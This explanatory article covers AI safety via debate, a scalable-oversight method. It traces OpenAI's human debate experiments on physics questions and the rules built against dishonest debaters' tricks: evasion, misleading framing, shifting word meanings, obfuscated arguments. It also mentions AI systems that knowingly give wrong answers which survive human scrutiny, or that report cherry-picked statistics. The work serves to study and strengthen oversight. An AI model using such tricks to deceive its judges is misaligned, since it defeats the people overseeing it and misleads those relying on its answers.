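# Human debate experiments on recursive argument trees and what they revealed

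## How settling one disputed claim can test a whole argument

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. Two debaters argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who won. In some versions, the debaters split an argument into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, split it in turn, and repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check directly. The method is meant for AI debaters, but in many of its early tests people served as both the debaters and the judge.

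Debate addresses a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their outputs, and this works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, gives a human example of how this can fail. If a physicist is paid according to how good their answers to physics questions look to a layperson, the pay rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

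Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a current case in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper and its code. The agent may have computed hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then written up the most surprising one. The paper can still look fine, and even an expert would find it very hard to judge the whole output directly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect this difficulty to grow as the gap between system and overseer widens. They also describe a worse possibility, in which the system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny.

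### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed turning supervision into a contest. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, which makes the game zero-sum. Developers would train a system by having it play against a copy of itself, much as DeepMind trained its Go programs. After training, nobody needs to hold the debate, because the system should by then open with an answer it could defend. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. treat as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

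The running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds better because it is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt ready to decide earlier. After Bob's opening, the judge might have felt sure of Bali, not having thought of passports, and after Alice's reply, sure of Alaska, not having heard of expedited service. Debaters also can't switch to a new answer. If Alice had answered Bali with "no, Hawaii", she should have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The debaters therefore follow one line of objection and reply out of a vast number of possible ones, without listing the beaches,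 the prices and the weather in February. If both are strong players, the outcome of that line is evidence of how the others would have gone.

### From one leaf to the whole tree

The vacation debate moves from objection to objection, but one can also lay out a dispute by asking what claims support an answer. An *argument tree* is a claim together with the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on. The *root claim* is the claim at the top, whose truth is in question. A *leaf* is a claim at the bottom of a branch, small enough for the judge to decide directly. The tree's *depth* is the number of levels below the root.

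Barnes and colleagues use a toy case about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, and the *dishonest debater*, whose assignment is to defend a worse answer by any argument the rules allow, claims that there are nine. Written out, the argument could look like this:

- There are nine primes up to 20.
  - There are five primes up to 10.
    - There are three primes up to 5.
    - There are two primes between 5 and 10.
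  - There are four primes between 10 and 20.

The sums are correct: three and two make five, and five and four make nine. So if the root claim is false, something beneath it must be false. The *honest debater*, who defends the correct answer truthfully, disputes the claim about primes up to 10, and that claim becomes the subject of the next round. This step is called *recursion*. In the next round the honest debater disputes the claim about primes between 5 and 10, which the judge can check by looking at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Only 7 is prime, so the dishonest debater loses the whole debate without the judge having to count the primes up to 20.

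Besides catching false arguments, the method supports a more valuable inference about true ones. Suppose the root claim is correct and the challenger, now the dishonest debater, wants to discredit it. At each level he can choose any branch, and he picks the most promising one until he reaches a leaf, which turns out to be sound. If there had been a flaw anywhere, he would have gone there instead, so the sound leaf is evidence for all the branches that nobody opened. Beth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI experiments, gave much the same explanation on the podcast AXRP in 2021, saying that if the search for a flawed leaf ends at a good one, one can be confident about the tree as a whole.

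How much one settled claim reveals about the whole argument depends on who picks it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves, any flaw would be in exactly one of them, and the judge starts at even odds that the argument is flawed. If someone picks a leaf at random and it proves sound, the probability of a flaw drops only from 50 percent to 49.97 percent. If the leaf is instead picked by a challenger who would find an existing flaw nine times out of ten, and it proves sound, the probability drops to about 9 percent. In general, if *p* is the judge's starting probability of a flaw and *c* is the chance that the debate would expose an existing flaw, the probability after a leaf proves sound is *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*), provided the judge never faults a sound leaf.

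Larger trees save the judge more work. Irving and colleagues apply debate to counting primes in ranges far too large to check number by number. Alice states the count for the full range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she is lying about, and they repeat the process on that half. For a range of about a billion numbers, thirty halvings reduce the dispute to a single number. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests one number for primality at the end.

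This example is based on a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The theorem concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning computation that grows only moderately with the size of the question. If the debaters play optimally, this judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solving takes. A judge who merely checks one system's proposed answer can handle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to verify. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that its use is limited by the assumption that the honest side can simulate an exponential number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and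 colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge needs to inspect only a few bits of the debate, a number that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Irving and his co-authors called the original theorem an analogy, since its judge is an algorithm and not a person.

### What the inference needs

Settling one disputed claim tests the whole argument only if the challenger can find the flaw, the claims keep the same meaning throughout the argument, and the judge decides the disputed claim correctly.

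Finding the flaw takes more than knowing that the conclusion is wrong. In the small prime tree, counting is enough to show which half is wrong. But an expert may know that an answer is wrong for reasons unrelated to the opponent's argument, and must then guess which branch to pick. In the formula above, *c* then moves back towards its value for random picking. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can cause this deliberately with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false conclusions in which neither debater can locate the flaw.

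Even in arithmetic, a claim's meaning can easily shift. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, and the leaf is true. But then the tree counts 5 twice and the sum is wrong. Each claim in the branch is true on some reading, but no single reading makes the whole branch sound. Dishonest debaters can therefore avoid refutation if they can choose the reading after seeing which claim is challenged.

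Irving, Christiano and Amodei measured something similar in their one experiment with machines. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels in all to a classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the lying program had to commit beforehand to a particular false digit, the honest program won 88.9 percent of the games. When any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, so that it could change its lie during the game, the honest program won 74.4 percent, a large drop. The game involved no language and no argument tree, so it is weak evidence of how people would fare.

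A judge may be able to decide a leaf without being familiar with its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof full of terms the judge has never met. If the debaters agree on three premises and disagree only about whether a fourth statement follows, a person with basic mathematical training may be able to see that it does without knowing what the terms mean. They were uneasy about relying on this, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Judges may also fail to apply the rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough, which differs from competitive debate, where debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, Bob should lose, but a judge may still side with him because of the moving one. OpenAI acknowledged in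 its announcement of the proposal, also called *AI safety via debate* (2018), that people might judge badly even after the debaters had narrowed the dispute to the simplest facts.

This is simplest when the root claim needs every one of its subclaims, but many root claims don't. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim rests on what most of the published papers in a field found, so exposing one bad paper usually doesn't refute it. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They doubted that people would find such debates easy to judge.

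### Why people played the machines

Only experiments can show whether human judges are good enough, and in 2018 and 2019 AI systems were far from being able to debate in ordinary language. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers should not wait for such systems. They proposed using people as the debaters, which would make the question one for social science, with no machine learning involved. They expected debate to amplify whatever ability or bias the judge brings to it. A judge above some threshold of ability would reach better answers than she could alone, while a judge below it would be swayed by whichever debater best exploited her biases. They admitted that the threshold was only an intuition and that nobody knew which side of it people fall on.

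A human debater cannot out-think a human judge the way a future AI system might, but the experimenter can give the debaters more knowledge than the judge by choosing experts or showing them evidence the judge does not see. This *expertise gap* stands in for the gap in intelligence. The experimenter also assigns one debater to lie, because both might otherwise tell the truth. Irving and Askell insisted that experiments should test whether the winning strategy is honest. An experiment with clumsy liars could make debate look better than it is.

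The experimenters wanted a task where they knew the right answer, the judge did not, and the wrong answer was plausible. A full proof had to be too long for one debater to write out within the limit, since otherwise the interaction would serve no purpose. The judge also needed some facts to check, because a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless. Finally, the dishonest debater's manner should not reveal that he was lying.

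In an early game at OpenAI, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. Each could reveal one pixel, the only statement in the game that could not be a lie. The honest player would pin the liar down to claims about smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel could settle the dispute, and in informal play the honest player usually won. But the judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because people struggle to invent details that quickly. An AI system might not, so the honest wins may reflect the limits of human liars more than the strength of debate. The liar won an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, because the layperson judging it had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed.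 In the next debate, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout.

Debate can also require fewer people than *factored evaluation*, in which each step of an argument is given to someone who does not see the rest. Barnes told AXRP that factored evaluation of a tree with 30 nodes requires 30 different people, because anyone who had worked on one node would carry knowledge to the next. A debate follows a single path down the same tree and requires two debaters and a judge.

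Language models have since learned to argue, and experimenters have given them the debaters' seats while keeping people as judges. Many of the later studies also dropped the tree. In an *unbranched debate* the judge reads the whole exchange, and no subclaim is singled out to settle it. The main experiments with human debaters or human judges, in order of date, are these:

- **2018:** Irving, Christiano and Amodei, informal cat-or-dog debates. Unbranched by rule, though the players narrowed the dispute themselves; human debaters.
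- **By early 2019:** Irving and Askell, informal expert debates. Unbranched; human debaters.
- **Second half of 2019:** Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI, physics questions. Unbranched at first, then branching; human debaters.
- **January 2020:** Ought (2020), a research organisation, argument trees about film reviews. Branching, with factored evaluation; human experts wrote the claims and rebuttals.
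- **2020:** Barnes and Christiano, further physics debates. Branching; human debaters.
- **2022:** Parrish and colleagues, two studies of reading comprehension. Unbranched; human debaters.
- **2023:** Michael and colleagues, questions about a text hidden from the judge. Unbranched; human debaters.
- **2024:** Khan and colleagues, also with a hidden text. Unbranched; AI debaters.
- **2025:** Rahman and colleagues, on judges with prior beliefs. Unbranched; AI debaters.
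- **2026:** Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Unbranched; AI debaters.

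## Rules that force debaters down to a single disputed claim

The OpenAI team held its first debates in free text and added the branching rules after those debates had gone wrong. Beth Barnes told AXRP that she had once thought debate unpromising because political debate is so dismal, but that as far as she could see, nobody had tried very hard to design a debate format that favours the truth. The team tried to design one, and most of its rules are easiest to understand alongside the tricks that prompted them.

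### Physics questions and lay judges

The debaters, who knew more physics than the judges, argued over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems in areas from mechanics to relativity. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader is asked whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the meltwater takes up that same volume. Such problems take careful thought about concepts like displacement but very little calculation.

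Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a written text, which the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only a few quotes. They settled on physics partly because the judge then has to follow a dispute about unfamiliar and confusing concepts, and they thought any workable form of debate would have to overcome that difficulty.

Good questions were hard to find. Smart, attentive judges had to get the answer wrong often while debaters reliably got it right, and the experimenters had to understand the problem well enough to tell which claims in a debate were true. The team avoided questions that one simple argument could settle, and heavy mathematics, where it was already fairly confident that debate would work. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find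 a convincing explanation of why. The experts knew the answer only from observation, so they had no argument to split into parts. Several other questions looked promising until someone started writing the dishonest argument and noticed that the "wrong" answer was pretty reasonable on a fair reading of the question.

The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It also wanted the experimenters and players to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. A positive result would be a set of rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest players. A negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem that no rule could fix, at least for some class of questions.

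To get there, the team ran debates, looked for what had gone wrong, changed the rules and ran more debates. It did this mostly in-house because the rules still had failures that were easy to find. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, which she described as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models. She played both sides of at least one debate. The team published a record of dishonest tricks that worked on people and of the rule changes meant to stop them. But neither its account of the 2019 work nor its December 2020 update included a table of win rates, so outsiders can't tell how close any version of the rules came to 90 percent.

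### How free-text debates failed

In the original, more conventional plan, debaters would take turns making statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts in large numbers. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy with an easier baseline, their accuracy before reading anything about the question, and a harder one, their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might support either the correct answer or an incorrect one. Later researchers called this kind of comparison *consultancy*.

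The Mechanical Turk workers tried to finish as fast as they could, and the team still worried about the quality of their judgments after screening for smart ones. So the team switched to better judges who could also talk with the debaters. The debates did not work reliably even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Haste and inattention can't explain this failure, so it is more informative than the trouble with the online workers.

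At that point the team replaced the statistical comparison with the 90 percent target, which was quicker to measure and let them change the rules faster. Unlike a comparison with a baseline, a fixed target doesn't show how much a debate adds to what judges could have worked out alone. The choice of questions partly made up for this, because the team needed questions that judges couldn't solve unaided.

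Evasion was the most common problem. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant, whether the overall density stayed constant, and why the honest answer was the same for two cases with different densities. According to Barnes and colleagues, he was pretending not to understand so that he could stall and take control of the debate. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions a debater had dodged. Often the two sides repeated slightly different versions of their most appealing point and never narrowed down what they disagreed about.

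Barnes thought the problem went deeper than the judges' reading skills. On AXRP, she gave the example of listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, each saying the other has made a mistake. However closely you listen, you can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. A judge who had to choose which one to examine would be guessing. The debaters know which mistake is real, so a good format should use that knowledge by letting them choose.

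Dishonest debaters could also gain a lot by setting the terms of the discussion. They would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims about each part that were individually true but together led to the wrong answer. Debates went worse when the dishonest side presented such an account compellingly and the honest side could only criticise it, than when the honest side built an argument. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed to similar imbalances between attack and defence in policy debate, a form of competitive debating. The team also worried that whoever spoke first or last might have an advantage. For these reasons, it wanted both debaters to build an argument and attack the other's, and to move at the same time.

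### The 2019 rules

The rules that the team considered most promising at the end of 2019 divide a debate into rounds:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it. In the opening round, these are their two answers to the question.
2. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, each consisting of two to four supporting claims. The claim or objection and its support may take up 250 characters in total.
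3. Both debaters then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They may make as many as they like within another 250 characters, and may object either to a particular supporting claim or to the way the claims fit together.
4. Each debater either concedes or challenges every objection to his or her own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument. A debater who challenges an objection is willing to stake the whole debate on its being wrong.
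5. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit, which caps the number of further rounds, goes down by one.
6. When the depth limit reaches zero, or when no challenged objection is left, the judge decides the current round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. With 500 characters each, two debaters can write at most 1,000 characters in a round, or roughly 170 words. The judge also sees the earlier rounds, but should read them mainly to understand what the last one is about. To save space, debaters can number a piece of text and later cite it by number. A debater may also quote from cross-examination instead of making an argument. In cross-examination, the opponent answers a question as they would have at an earlier point in the debate.

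The team had not worked out how to choose among several challenged objections, so to be conservative it let the dishonest debater choose. He can then avoid the weak spot in his own argument and pick whatever looks weakest in his opponent's. An honest debater who wins anyway has won under harder conditions than the method would have to handle in practice. The last round will therefore often be about a piece of the honest argument, and the honest debater must be able to defend every objection and every challenge she makes, because any of them may decide the debate.

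The depth limit also drew criticism. In the forum discussion *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) pointed out that debaters who know when the debate will end can make indefensible statements in the last round, when nobody has time to attack them. One round earlier, they can make statements that nobody could refute in a single round, and so on back to the start. He suggested ending debates at random, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny. Paul Christiano, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that judges should allow for this. If a debater asserts X because of Y and Z with no rounds left, he said, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. That may well be the right policy, but it requires judges to distinguish self-evident claims from ones that merely sound plausible, in a subject they don't know.

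A debate can also end early because the debaters have conceded every objection. The rules told judges to assume in that case that a debate would more likely than not have led them to accept any of those objections, and that there were no other obvious ones worth raising. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains by making any objection that has a better than 10 percent chance of success, so many of his objections will be bad. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if that gives her a better chance of winning than conceding it would. She may therefore concede a bad but harmless objection, and the judge would be mistaken to treat her concession as a sign that the objection was sound. The team had no better instruction to offer, because what a judge should infer from a concession depends on when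 debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

### Nine primes, round by round

The false claim of nine primes up to 20 shows how these rules work in practice. Three rounds are enough to settle it, which takes a depth limit of two:

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
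| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

In the first round, the dishonest debater could support his answer with the tree shown earlier. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10. If he concedes, his argument has four primes in each half, which adds up to her answer of eight. So he has to challenge her objection, and the number of primes up to 10 becomes the subject of the second round.

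There he claims three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. Before writing her objection, the honest debater uses cross-examination to ask what "between 5 and 10" means, and he answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. She then objects that this range contains only one prime. He must again concede or challenge. If he concedes, the total is four, which contradicts his claim of five. If he challenges, he has to defend the claim in a third round, where no objections remain open and the judge can look at the five numbers in the range.

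He would also have lost if he had answered her question by including 5 in the range, which would have counted it twice. She would then have objected that the two claims, though both true, don't add up to five primes. The rules therefore need to allow objections to how claims are combined as well as to individual claims. Otherwise, he could have avoided losing by moving his error from the claims to the addition.

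At each level, then, the dishonest debater can concede and lose the claim he was trying to support, or challenge and defend something smaller.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

The judge in these debates was told that both debaters would do their best to persuade, but to assume that at least one of them never lied or misled. A debater whom the judge caught lying or misleading should therefore lose, and the judge could treat any claim on which both debaters agreed as true. Barnes and colleagues thought this would be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments, since the judge only had to look for evidence of a lie.

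The assumption was true in the experiments because the team had told one player to be honest, but nothing guarantees it with two AI debaters. The team argued that it doesn't have to be true. If a judge who follows the instruction prefers an honest debater to a dishonest one more than half the time, whatever strategy the dishonest one uses, then honesty is the best strategy, and two debaters who play optimally will both be honest. How the judge would treat two liars doesn't affect this result, because neither would be playing optimally.

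The team doubted that this would be enough for training. An AI system learns by small improvements, but a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives no credit to a debater who lies a little less than before. Such a system might never learn to play honestly, even if honest play would win. In the comments on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues, a reader argued that the problem might be milder than it looks. If debates between two liars usually end when one of them gets caught, the more blatant liar will tend to get caught first, and the other will be rewarded for lying less. The reader added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points, because a liar in trouble will quickly start to argue that the point doesn't matter.

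A judge who assumes too much can also do harm. abramdemski considered a version of debate in which one player answers first and the other must give a different answer. After enough training, the first player would nearly always give the correct answer. A judge who knew this would accept weak arguments from that player, so the debate would stop rewarding good ones. The OpenAI format avoids this problem by having both debaters argue at once, so there is no first speaker for the judge to trust.

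By July 2020 the team had changed the instruction and simply told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable, Christiano wrote in the same discussion. He explained that this could still favour the honest side, because a claim does little for the debater who makes it if it is so loose that its opposite would sound just as reasonable. A debater whose claims are simple enough to back up conclusively in the remaining rounds helps the judge more, and Christiano reported that the more helpful debater usually won. He gave no figures, and he did not think more precise instructions were the method's most pressing need at that point.

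### Repairs in 2020

During 2020 the team kept finding ways for dishonest debaters to win, and Barnes and Christiano listed these in their December update, along with the changes they had made. One change was to ask judges which of two answers to a question was better, instead of whether a claim was true. It can be hard to say whether a statement is true. Philosophers have long argued over "The King of France is bald", for example, because France has no king and neither "true" nor "false" seems quite right. Debaters now supported their answers with smaller questions and answers, and could offer alternative answers to their opponent's questions.

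Misleading framing had survived the earlier rules. A dishonest debater could still give supporting answers that were all correct but created a false overall impression, and an opponent who had to pick one answer to dispute would find nothing wrong with any of them. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument. In 2020 the team went further and added a standing question to every round, asking which main answer was better given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater could choose this as the next thing to debate and explain there why the implication was misleading. (Dishonest debaters who changed the meaning of their words between rounds called for a different remedy, cross-examination.)

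The team also had trouble with how to choose the next branch. They had tried picking at random between the two debaters' proposals, but a dishonest debater could keep proposing the same question whenever the choice fell to him, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. Barnes told AXRP that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

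Under the team's fix, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next question. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater chooses, and if both would, the team selects one of them at random. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice takes away 0.05. An honest debater who knows of a flaw four levels down, and makes every choice on the way, gives up 0.2 points to win 1. A dishonest debater who faces a sound argument loses 0.05 points with each choice and never reaches a flaw that would earn them back. The rule works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. If she has to search for it, she faces the same mounting losses that should deter the dishonest debater.

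The newer rules also relaxed the principle that the last round decides everything. In 2019, once debaters disagreed about a subclaim, the judge ignored the larger disagreement that had led to it. Christiano wrote in July 2020 that debaters would now return to the original question after debating the subclaim. They could then make new arguments, and one of them might realize he should concede. A debater who had made an untenable claim earlier would still receive a penalty for it, in addition to any loss from the subclaim debate.

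Rules about who speaks when were not enough to let debaters state probabilities honestly. Physics experts are often unsure of a particular step, and honest debaters should be able to admit it. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being true, and her opponent gives it 99.99 percent. His answer looks better whenever the claim is true, which is 98 percent of the time, so debaters who want to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that stating one's true probability gives the best result on average.

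With a logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to what turned out to be the case. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the opponent's exaggerated one, the honest debater's average advantage is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. In the example it comes to about 0.086 per claim. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater can expect to gain about 2 points in the 98 cases where he looks better and to lose about 10.6 points in the two where he looks worse. His frequent small wins no longer pay. The rule does assume that somebody can eventually establish which claims were true, and in a debate this means relying on the judge's decisions at the leaves.

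Some claims also depend on each other. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and together prove the honest answer wrong. The honest debater is confident of her answer for other reasons, so she knows that A and B can't both be true, but she can't tell which is false. If she gives each a 50 percent probability and the judge treats them as independent, she appears to accept a 25 percent chance that her opponent is right. Under the revised rules, both debaters answer each of a player's questions as if that player's earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can now say that A has a 50 percent chance of being true and that, if A is true, B has none. This accurately states what she knows, but it doesn't help her find out whether the error is in A or in B.

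### Judges, definitions and hired liars

Some of the team's problems came from the experiments and had little to do with debate itself. Even carefully chosen physics problems could be ambiguous, and debaters were sometimes unsure which simplifications to make and therefore which answer was correct. Debates about the wording of a textbook question reveal little about supervising AI, so the team appointed a "question-definer" to rule on what the original question meant. This person had about as much physics ability as a judge and saw other problems from the same set to learn the usual assumptions. The question-definer answered debaters' queries about the wording without seeing the debate or knowing the correct answer.

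Judges were still a weak point. The team recruited some of them through Positly, a service that finds online participants for studies, and got poor judgments, which Barnes and Christiano attributed at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. The team then introduced a short test of attentiveness and critical reasoning, along with a physics quiz much easier than the debate problems. To qualify, a candidate had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics question wrong, which preserved the expertise gap. Results from such judges would apply to careful people with limited knowledge of a subject, and would be weak evidence of how unscreened members of the public might judge.

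By August 2020 the rules seemed good enough to test against determined opponents. Barnes posted a call for people to play the dishonest debater against OpenAI's trained honest debaters. She wanted people who knew physics well, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. The problems were mostly harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, with a few puzzles about probability and statistics, and judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to decide the final round. OpenAI also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. This offer reflects the team's prediction that the better answer would win if its defender understood why it was better and had practised the honest strategy a bit.

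The plan was to start with a few adversaries, fix any flaws they found in the set-up, and then test it harder by adding more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins. When Barnes and Christiano reported the work that December, they believed they had fixes for every trick described here. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which they thought a dishonest debater could construct for every physics question they had studied.

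## Shifting meanings and the use of cross-examination

Splitting debates into rounds made it harder for dishonest debaters to change the subject, but easier for them to change the meaning of their words. When a claim becomes the subject of the next round, it loses most of its surrounding text, so the debater who made it can choose whichever reading suits the new challenge. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with every stricter format they considered, including formal styles of argument and rules that made debaters commit to claims in advance.

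The length limits made the problem of shifting meanings worse. It is hard to refer precisely to a physical concept in 250 characters, especially one the judge has never encountered. And the judge can't simply rule against whoever makes an ambiguous statement, because honest debaters inevitably make ambiguous statements too.

### The iceberg's displacement

One case came up in a physics debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside.)

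Some made-up numbers show what is wrong with this. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. To float, it has to displace 90 kilograms of water, or 90 litres. At first, the 90 litres below the waterline might consist of 70 litres of ice and a 20-litre bubble. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 90 litres instead of 70, but the ice and air together displaced 90 litres to begin with, so the water level doesn't change and nothing spills.

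"The iceberg's displacement" could mean either of these quantities. If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, her opponent says he meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase. If she disputes that the increase would make the water spill over, he says he meant the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, and an increase in that would raise the water level. Either way, a judge who looks only at the disputed claim will find his defence of it sound.

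In general terms, he argues for a conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. No reading of X makes both claims true, since X is true on one reading but implies Y only on another, on which it is false. But he only ever has to defend one of the two claims. Barnes and colleagues compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend.

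The honest debater could resolve a phrase with only two possible meanings by asking the dishonest debater which one he meant, but "the iceberg's displacement" has several more. It could refer to the space the ice takes up under water or to the volume of water that its weight displaces. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The displaced fluid could include air as well as water. If ruling out all the wrong readings takes more text than the judge can read, at least two readings will always remain, and the dishonest debater can wait until he is challenged before choosing between them.

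The honest debater can also try to explain the trick by telling the judge that her opponent needed the total displacement to increase when he argued that the water would spill over, but is now defending only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. They thought volume and displacement were fairly easy for a judge to understand, and expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

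### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down at the start every claim they might later use. She told AXRP this was hopeless because nobody can list everything they might need to say to an opponent who is looking for a question they haven't prepared for. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater who doesn't know what happened later.

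This became cross-examination. It defines a statement as meaning whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. With AI debaters, it works like this:

1. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer in cross-examination.
2. The opponent later chooses one of these texts and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
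3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing which branch the debate has since taken.
4. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten. The copies can't communicate with each other.
5. The opponent chooses which answer to show the judge, and the transcript states who gave it.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it until someone quotes from it. Shah and colleagues describe a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the current context, asks whether some proposition is true, and brings the answer back to the debate.

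Cross-examination leaves a dishonest debater without a good option, because the copy being questioned doesn't know whether "only the ice" or "the ice and the air" will help him later. If all the copies give the same answer, he is committed to one reading, and the honest debater can attack whichever claim is false on that reading. If their answers vary, she can show the judge the contradiction. A debater who picked between the two answers at random would give the same one ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. If he gave the less common answer one time in ten, ten questions would expose a contradiction about 65 percent of the time, and his usual answer would be predictable enough for her to treat it as a commitment.

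Barnes and colleagues thought the most likely way to break the method was evasion, where a debater says nothing specific enough to be wrong or inconsistent. But they argued that he has to make specific claims at some point to argue for anything. If he says that a claim can't really be called true or false, he can't rely on it later, because his opponent can quote his answer. Still, they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might succeed.

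Letting the questioner choose which answer to show could also hurt honest debaters. Someone who misspeaks one time in twenty has about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten answers, and the judge may see only that answer. A reader of the writeup asked whether honest arguments might run into similar trouble by using one term in two senses. For example, a debater might square *x* in one place but not in another, so that it stands for 4 in the first and 2 in the second. The reader thought showing the context would probably prevent this.

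### The iceberg debate with cross-examination

In the worked example by Barnes and colleagues, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only to the volume of ice. There are three possible replies:

- **Only the ice.** She accepts that this volume increases and disputes that it makes the water spill over. For the water to spill, the total displacement would have to increase, and his claim doesn't imply that.
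- **The ice and the air.** She disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. On this reading the iceberg includes the air, and the air escapes instead of sinking.
- **Neither, or no clear answer.** She rephrases the question to deal with his complaint. If he still won't answer, she quotes him to show the judge that he is being evasive.

Barnes and colleagues expected the honest debater to win reliably in the first two cases. They only hoped she would in the third, where the judge has to decide whether the debater is dodging a fair question or objecting to a bad one. That decision depends partly on physics, which the judge doesn't know well.

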